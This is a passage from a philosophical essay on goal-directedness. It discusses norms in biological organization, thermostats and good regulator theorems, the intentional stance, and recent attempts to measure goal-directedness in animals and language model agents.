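| Possible reply | Corti's answer |
|---|---|
| Closure explains why the parts are there | The explanation is causal, and causal explanations do not imply norms |
| "Exist" means "be produced" or "be maintained" | Production and maintenance are causal too |
| The whole organism would cease to exist, not just a part | The conditions for the whole to exist are also causal |
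| Nobody could conceive of the part outside the organization | This only follows from how the theory defines its terms, much as "wife" implies "husband" |
| The existence of living things is valuable | This needs a separate argument, and it may not fit a naturalistic theory |
| Organisms do things in order to exist | The theory defines "doing" causally, so the phrase adds no norm |

Corti thinks the same gap explains an objection by Garson. The parts of a panic attack may keep one another going, so the attack may have closure, but it would be strange to say that the parts ought to keep the panic going.

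Corti seems to be right that "ought" does not follow. The weaker claim that the enzymes must make fats if the cell is to go on living still holds, but in the same sense the sun must warm the sea if there is to be rain. Organizational theorists can point out that a cell's activity maintains the conditions for that same activity, which is a reason to call survival the cell's goal but not a reason why the cell ought to survive. William James made a similar point in 1890, in a passage that Bauer quotes. He complained that people treat survival as "a sort of actual should-be", when an animal's organs are physically indifferent to whether it lives.

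Corti suggests three other routes for organizational theorists. They could add a concept of value to the theory, explain more fully what inner teleology is, or stipulate that a part ought to do whatever it contributes to the organization. Stipulation seems the most promising, because one can justify a definition by how much it helps to explain, as Millikan does with hers. "Ought" would then have a modest meaning, since a part that fell short would fail to meet a useful standard but would not violate a law of nature.

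Ceasing to exist is also a crude standard. A heart that pumps a fifth less blood than usual may not kill anyone, so the argument from survival does not show that anything is wrong with it. Barandiaran and Rama propose a finer standard, based on what the parts of the body need from one another. The other organs need the heart to pump at a certain rate, and that rate changes with the circumstances, just as someone who has held their breath for two minutes needs to breathe faster.

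### Error as a failure of coordination

Barandiaran and Rama extend this idea to behavior. When someone bends toward a fridge, the movement depends on a leg to take their weight, and opening the hand depends on the arm having brought it to the handle. On their account, an error is a breakdown in this coordination.

Although they treat goals as short-lived attractors, they recognize that an attractor alone leaves no room for error. If a system's goal were whatever state it ended up in, it could never fail, and the goal of every living thing would be to die. They therefore add requirements for the whole course of an action:

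- It must begin in a way that depends on the goal.
- The agent must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method.
- After succeeding, the agent must move on to something else.
- After failing, it must try again in a way that is sensitive to the goal, or give up in a way that affects what it does next.

Someone at a party who finds no ginger ale in the fridge might look in the pantry, then go to a shop, then try a café. A broken washing machine that repeats the same program forever does not meet the last two requirements.

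Barandiaran and Rama's main example is a mistake that infants make at about 8 to 12 months old. An experimenter hides a toy in place A at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again. Infants make the mistake more often after more trials at A, and less often if they stand to search instead of sitting. Barandiaran and Rama adopt an explanation from the psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith. The memory of earlier reaches draws the infant toward A, while the short-term memory of the toy draws the infant toward B, so the infant may look toward one place and move toward the other.

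The lack of coordination between looking and reaching explains how the infant's mistake happens better than it explains why it is a mistake. If an infant looks toward B and reaches toward A, the mismatch alone does not show which movement is wrong. Reaching toward A is wrong because the infant is trying to get the toy and the toy is at B. Barandiaran and Rama can say this because they treat both movements as means to getting the toy. But then the goal supplies the standard, and the lack of coordination explains why the infant fails to meet it.

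An infant can also fail with perfect coordination. If the experimenter secretly moved the toy, the infant might look and reach toward the same empty place. Barandiaran and Rama could say that reaching for a toy relies on the toy being there, so something has still gone wrong. That is reasonable, but "incoordination" then covers any case in which the world does not meet the goal's requirements.

Corti's objection seems to apply here too, since Barandiaran and Rama ultimately base behavioral norms on how a network of habits maintains itself. They compare a habit to a river that deepens its own bed. They say a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, so they look for behavioral norms in the whole network. But a network of compulsive habits can also maintain itself, and it does not follow that anyone ought to keep it.

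Their requirements do bring out a useful difference between failing and responding to failure. A missile that flies past an aircraft and continues until its fuel runs out has failed, but the failure doesn't change what it does. Ashby's homeostat changes its settings when they fail and stops changing them when they work. Barandiaran and Rama would not say the homeostat has a purpose of its own, because they think designers and users assign the goals of artifacts. Still, it shows that a system can respond to failure without having to maintain itself.

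### What remains without value

In a 2015 article, Bauer gives an account of norms without mentioning value. He distinguishes two ways of keeping a system in a certain state. A preventative constraint stops the system from leaving the state, while a counteractive one lets it leave and then brings it back. He thinks only counteractive constraints give rise to norms, because only they attach a consequence, correction, to being in the wrong state.

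On this account, a body temperature of 39 °C on a hot day is incorrect because sweating tends to lower it, not because it is harmful. The harm helps explain why animals have such mechanisms. But during a fever, the body may shiver until it reaches 39 °C and then stay there, so the same temperature would be correct.

Bauer also considers a flatworm lying in the open. On his account, this state is incorrect because the worm's light-sensing cells make it move until it is under cover, not because something may eat it. He accepts the surprising consequence that if those cells stopped working, lying in the open would no longer be incorrect.

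The definition also seems to imply that a marble halfway up the side of a bowl is in an incorrect position. One could exclude the marble by requiring the correction to use a separate energy supply, through a part that one could disconnect. The account would then give a thermostat a standard of error without implying that the error is bad for anyone.

A standard for the thermostat itself is much harder to find. If its dial is set to 20 °C and its sensor reads 5 degrees too low, it controls the room's temperature just as a working thermostat set to 25 °C would, whatever the weather. Its behavior therefore does not show whether it is a faulty thermostat set to 20 °C or a working one with the wrong number printed on its dial.

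Millikan raises a general form of this problem for Cummins's account of functions. A washing machine or an animal, considered simply as a piece of matter, does not determine which changes count as damage and which are just changes of state. The question also has to be settled for the thermostat, and different claims about it need different kinds of support:

| Claim about the thermostat | What would make it true |
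|---|---|
| The room is colder than the temperature at which the controller's error is zero | How the controller works now |
| The sensor reads lower than most sensors of its type | The readings of other sensors |
| The sensor does not do what its makers installed it to do | The makers' intentions |
| The room is too warm for the people in it | The effect of the heat on them |
| The fault is bad for the thermostat | Nothing, unless thermostats have interests |

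A value-free account can keep the first two claims, and also the third if it includes history. The second would be false if the factory had made every sensor with the same fault. Without history or a comparison with other devices, the account has to give up the idea that a broken regulator has malfunctioned. A thermostat that can no longer switch on the heating would have lost its goal. The account also has to give up the idea that failing to reach a goal is bad in itself, or that a system ought to have the goal it has.

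Nguyen argues that anyone who replaces the ordinary idea of a function with a value-free one should admit to changing the idea. This may be fair for functions, since most people probably assume that a heart's pumping is good for its owner. The argument is less convincing for goals, because people already say that a missile missed without thinking this was bad for the missile. Similarly, a burglar who cannot open a safe has failed even if everyone, including the burglar, is better off.

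## Whether goals belong to the system or to its description

An engineer can predict when a thermostat will switch on the boiler without mentioning the thermostat's goal of 20 °C. So the goal might be a fact about the thermostat, or it might only be a convenient way to describe it.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in ascribing goals and beliefs to a system when this helps us predict what it will do, an approach he called the intentional stance. In principle, one could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits and the laws of physics, but that would take far too long. It is quicker to assume that the computer wants to win and will protect its queen. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Bellot, Richens and Everitt give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food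 scarce. This description helps people guess how bears will behave as the climate changes.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) point out that on Dennett's view, several descriptions of a system's goals can be equally valid, as long as each predicts well in its own context. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement only shows how well a system fits the framework someone has chosen to describe it.

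Okasha asks whether biologists state facts when they talk about goals. Some of this talk clearly isn't literal, as when biologists may say that a female rat kills her malformed offspring because she knows they won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on them. Other statements sound more factual, such as the claim that a swallow flying south has the goal of reaching a warmer climate. If people only project goals onto nature, biologists could either stop mentioning them or keep them as a useful fiction.

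Okasha notes that Mayr and Nagel both assumed that goal-directedness is an objective property that defines a natural kind. He doubts this partly because biologists don't use "goal-directed" as a technical term. That may count against a natural kind, but not against there being facts about goals. For example, whether something weighs more than a kilogram is a fact, even though the things that do are not a natural kind.

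### Weeds and poisons

A description can be useful without its truth depending on who uses it. For example, people find it very useful to know whether a plant is poisonous, but the answer does not depend on what they want, unlike whether the plant is a weed, which depends on what a gardener wants.

Bedau's objections to making goals depend on human interest count against treating goals like weeds. He mentions undiscovered organisms and the marble that someone cares about, and he points out that if goals depended on human interest, none could exist without people.

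These are good objections, but Dennett's view need not make goals depend on anyone's interest. Its defenders can say that a trilobite had the goal of finding food if this description *would have* helped an observer predict its behavior, even though there were no observers. That is a claim about trilobites, so its truth doesn't depend on anyone's interest in them.

How much a description helps depends on what the observer already knows. Someone who could track every particle in a falcon would gain nothing from knowing that it was after a starling. But the falcon would still turn whenever the starling swerved, and this pattern makes the description useful to everyone else. In this respect, whether a system has a goal seems to depend more on what the system does than on who is describing it.

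### Every good regulator

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a paper whose title claimed that anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of it. If they were right, successful regulation would require something inside the regulator that corresponds to the world outside.

Their theorem is narrower than the title. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states roughly that an optimal regulator that is as simple as possible is a homomorphic image of the system it regulates. An optimal regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, and a homomorphic image is a simplified copy that may merge some of the original's states.

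The heating system with the outdoor thermometer supplies exactly one amount of heat for each outdoor temperature, and in this thin sense its output is a model of the weather. Suppose a wasteful version sometimes supplies 10 extra units of heat and runs a fan that removes them. It keeps the room just as steady, but it no longer always responds to the same weather in the same way. This version is an optimal regulator, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because it is needlessly complex.

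The theorem also does not determine which outcome is the goal. A heater that kept the room at exactly 5 °C would make the outcome just as predictable.

### A thermostat with beliefs

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates as it receives new information. However, they change what it means for a regulator to have a model.

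They begin with a system and its environment, whose combined states change step by step according to fixed rules. An observer chooses a "good set" G, which contains the combined states that count as success. The system is a good regulator if there is a set R of combined states that meets three conditions:

1. R is not empty.
2. Whenever the system and its environment are in R, they will be in R at the next step too.
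3. Every state in R is also in G.

Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when its heater is on and cools by one degree per step when the heater is off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 21 °C or above, switches it on at 19 °C or below, and otherwise leaves it as it is.

| Heater and room now | Room at the next step | Heater after the new reading |
|---|---|---|
| On, 19 °C | 20 °C | Stays on |
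| On, 20 °C | 21 °C | Switches off |
| Off, 21 °C | 20 °C | Stays off |
| Off, 20 °C | 19 °C | Switches on |

These four states lead only to one another, so the set of all four can be R. If the good set is all temperatures from 19 to 21 °C, the thermostat is a good regulator.

The observer then derives the thermostat's beliefs from R. The heater is on only when the room is at 19 or 20 °C, so a thermostat in the "on" state "believes" that the room is at one of these temperatures. In the "off" state it "believes" that the room is at 20 or 21 °C. These beliefs change sensibly. One step of heating should bring a room at 19 or 20 °C to 20 or 21 °C. If the sensor then reads 21, a perfect reasoner would conclude that the room is at 21 °C. The thermostat switches to "off" and "believes" that the room is at 20 or 21 °C, which is true but less precise. Virgo and colleagues allow this loss of detail,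 which they count as forgetting.

The beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop is always in the same state, so its only belief is that the door is somewhere in R. It still counts as a regulator because the definition requires only that things stay in the good set, not that the system compensate for anything. "Regulation" in this sense is much weaker than Nagel's directive organization.

Virgo and colleagues say that the goal and the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system. The observer has to decide what counts as the system, what it is trying to do, and how it is doing it. The thermostat is equally good at keeping the room between 10 and 30 °C, or below the boiling point of water, since both sets also contain R. If the observer picks the smallest set that works, the goal is wherever the room settles, regardless of the dial setting.

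The observer chooses which goal G to ask about, but whether the thermostat regulates with respect to G depends on the thermostat. For example, no R exists for the goal of keeping the room at or below 18 °C, because at any such temperature the heater comes on and warms the room past 18 °C. Anyone who proposed this goal would be wrong about the thermostat. Virgo and colleagues likewise accept that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system.

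### How far ahead a model predicts

In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) try to find an objective way to grade goal-directedness. They use the free energy principle, which describes self-organizing systems as if they were keeping their sensory input unsurprising according to a model of its causes. The surprisal of an observation o is −log P(o), where P(o) is the probability the model gives it, so less likely observations have higher surprisal. Free energy is surprisal plus a measure of how far the system's current estimate of the causes is from the best estimate the model allows. A system can reduce free energy by changing its estimate, as when an animal concludes that it is hot, or by acting, as when the animal moves into the shade.

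Beni and Friston grade systems by how far ahead their models reach. They count a cooling cup of tea as goal-directed in a very basic sense, with a rate of cooling that depends only on the present difference in temperature between the tea and the room. They put evolution in the same group because natural selection involves no foresight. Someone who adds cold milk to her tea has a deeper model, since she compares what would happen with and without it. She can weigh the risk of scalding her tongue against what a careful sip would tell her about the temperature. Her expectations are present states, so the future does not have to affect the present.

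It is not always clear whether such a model is in the system or only in the description. Beni and Friston write that sophisticated systems "look as if they" evaluate the consequences of different choices. In a note, they warn against taking the features of this kind of model as literal representations of the system.

One can test whether the tea drinker has her own model of what the milk will do by telling her that the milk is warm. She will probably leave it out, although neither the tea nor the milk has changed, because her representation of the milk's effect has changed. Nothing similar can be done to the cup of tea, so in that case the model belongs to the physicist who describes it.

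The falcon seems to predict the starling's path, but its steering rule contains no prediction. If that rule fully explains the pursuit, the prediction belongs only to the description, and grading the falcon by a predictive model would credit it with foresight it doesn't have. Beni and Friston's grades are therefore objective only when there is independent evidence that the system contains the model.

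### Scoring behavior by how well a goal predicts it

If a goal is worth ascribing when it helps to predict behavior, we can try to measure how much it helps. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) do this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* with a score they hope will help researchers track goal-directedness in AI systems. Their simplest example is a mouse that sees cheese on one side and moves left or right.

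Suppose that the mouse moves toward the cheese 90 percent of the time. The score compares two predictions of each move. One is a guess at random, which gives each direction a probability of one half. The other assumes that the mouse is after the cheese but makes mistakes. To avoid assuming anything more, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random behavior that is compatible with a given rate of success, and they choose whichever rate predicts the mouse best. Here that is 90 percent. The score is the average advantage of the second prediction:

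0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits

Subtraction gives the same result. A random choice between two options has 1 bit of uncertainty and the mouse's choices have 0.469 bits, a difference of 0.531 bits. For 80 percent, the same formula gives 0.278 bits, which MacDermott and colleagues report as 0.19 because they use natural logarithms.

| How often the mouse moves toward the cheese | Score in bits | Score in natural units |
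|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.278 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 0.37 |

The score measures evidence that the mouse isn't moving at random. A record of 18 moves toward the cheese out of 20 is about 1,600 times as likely for a mouse that moves toward it 90 percent of the time as for one that moves at random.

In the last row of the table, a mouse that nearly always runs away from the cheese gets the same score as one that nearly always runs toward it, because its moves are just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note this and suggest giving the avoiding mouse a negative score instead.

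A mouse searching a maze that contains no cheese scores zero for the goal of getting cheese, because nothing it does affects whether it gets any. Rajcic and Søgaard use a similar case to argue that such measures cannot distinguish searching from wandering. The cat at the empty mousehole poses the same difficulty. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a low score shows a lack of evidence in the variables someone chose to measure, not necessarily the lack of a goal.

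### Rival goals

A high predictive score doesn't show that the goal it is based on is the right one, because another goal might predict the same behavior equally well. Scheffler raised a similar problem with his example of a cat that would have gone after cream as well as mice.

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal area while avoiding a cliff. They widened the area from one square to four and considered an optimal agent at each width. As the area grew, the agent's score for its actual goal fell, because more ways of moving would have succeeded, but its score for whichever goal best fitted its behaviour stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest squares in the area, so its goal looked like reaching only those squares.

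The measure can also give a higher score to a means than to the end it serves. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. If the mouse can eat only by reaching a certain square, it will score at least as high for reaching the square as for eating.

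Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger. They take such questions to show that goal-directedness is not an objective property. But experiments such as replacing the cheese or feeding the mouse first could help answer several of these questions. If no experiment would distinguish two goals, it may be better to conclude that the mouse's goal is not that specific. A score also doesn't become subjective just because it depends on the chosen framework. The measured length of a coastline depends on the length of the ruler, but the coast still determines the result for any given ruler.

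### Conditions that nobody has tested

Bellot and colleagues prove that even perfect knowledge of an agent's past behavior may not be enough to predict what it will do in new conditions. In one of their examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and aims for as many good outcomes as possible. It knows exactly how well each treatment works for its current patients. Doctors want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure.

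Bellot and colleagues describe two sets of beliefs the AI might have about how blood pressure affects the outcome. Both fit everything anyone has observed, but they imply different success rates for the new patients:

| Patients and beliefs | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Present patients, either set of beliefs | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, first set of beliefs | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, second set of beliefs | 80% | 40% |

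The AI will choose B for the new patients if it holds the first set of beliefs, and A if it holds the second. An observer who knows the AI's goal but has only watched it treat the present patients can't predict its choice. Bellot and colleagues also show that past behavior can sometimes rule out a choice, especially if the new conditions were already common among the old cases.

This is a problem for treating a goal as only a summary of past behavior, because we are supposed to be able to use a goal to predict what a system would do if things were different. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their score measures prediction only in the conditions in which the system was observed. They suggest that deliberately changing those conditions might distinguish true goals from ones that merely happened to fit the observed behavior.

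### Tests of language models

Behavior can also fall short of a goal because a system lacks the ability to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

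In one task, a model had to measure blocks with a noisy instrument and then build the tallest tower it could from two of them. Suppose, for illustration, that two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, that a model with the same measuring ability could reach 18 cm, and that this model reaches 17 cm. Its score is 2/3, because it gained 2 cm of the possible 3 cm over random choice.

To find out how well each model could measure, Everitt and colleagues also had it measure a block and do nothing else. All the models, from early 2025 or before, took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step in building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once. Most of the models scored below the maximum on at least some tasks, and encouraging them in the prompt helped only somewhat.

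The score covers only the goal stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained models to finish quickly or keep their answers short. A model that measures each block once might be making little effort to build a tower or pursuing brevity very effectively.

### Looking for the goal inside

Looking inside a system might settle some of these questions, as it did for the steam engine's governor and the freezer with an impossible set point. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using an OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, that had to navigate a grid to a goal square. They trained a small network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. The maps were blurry, but the goal appeared within two squares of its true position on average,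 even on the largest grids.

On average, about 58 percent of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed map. These moves may show only that the model misrepresented where things were, although from behavior alone they would count as evidence that it lacked the goal.

This evidence has limits. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the reconstructed maps. When Arghal and colleagues altered, one layer at a time, the internal activity from which they had reconstructed the maps, the model's choices did not change, so they have not shown that it uses these maps to choose its moves. Even if it did, a map that marks the goal square would not amount to a goal, because an agent avoiding that square would also need to know its location.

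Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's connection strengths which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that goals are not directly encoded in such networks, since very different connection strengths can produce the same behavior, but they admit that the fault could lie with the classifier. A goal need not be represented by the same pattern in every system. A dial and a line of code can both set a thermostat to 20 °C, and changing either one shows what it does.

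### Borrowed goals

A machine's goal might instead belong to the people who made it. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, argue that a machine's apparent agency reflects that of its creators. Like Jonas, they emphasize that living things must keep working to stay alive. An organism makes its own materials and descends from other organisms, whereas people design and build the hardware that an AI runs on. They also ask whether the AI itself or its maker would judge its success.

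*Regulatory Intentionality in Artificial Systems* (2025) defends the opposite view, though not in reply to them. It bases a minimal kind of directedness on how a system regulates itself, and rejects Dennett's approach for making directedness depend too much on interpretation. To qualify, a system must correct its errors, respond suitably in many different circumstances, and change with experience, among other conditions, but it need not be alive. A language model that only produces text does not qualify, but an agent that acts, detects the results and adjusts might.

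Another condition is that the system's own processes maintain its structure, and Soto and Sonnenschein could say that no present machine meets it. The article is also inconsistent about thermostats, which it gives as the simplest case of regulatory directedness and later excludes. Its main point is still a good one, because whether a system corrects errors and learns from them doesn't depend on who is describing it.

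Soto and Sonnenschein's argument is about goals that come from a system's maker, which are different from goals assigned by someone describing the system. It therefore doesn't show that goals belong to the description. An archaeologist who dug up a working thermostat could find out what temperature it was set to without knowing anything about its manufacturer.

Trained systems also do things nobody asked for. Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in some of their grids. The model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves there were toward the key. They suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. The association may well have come from people, but nobody gave the model the goal of collecting keys. The researchers found the tendency by rearranging the grids and watching what the model did.
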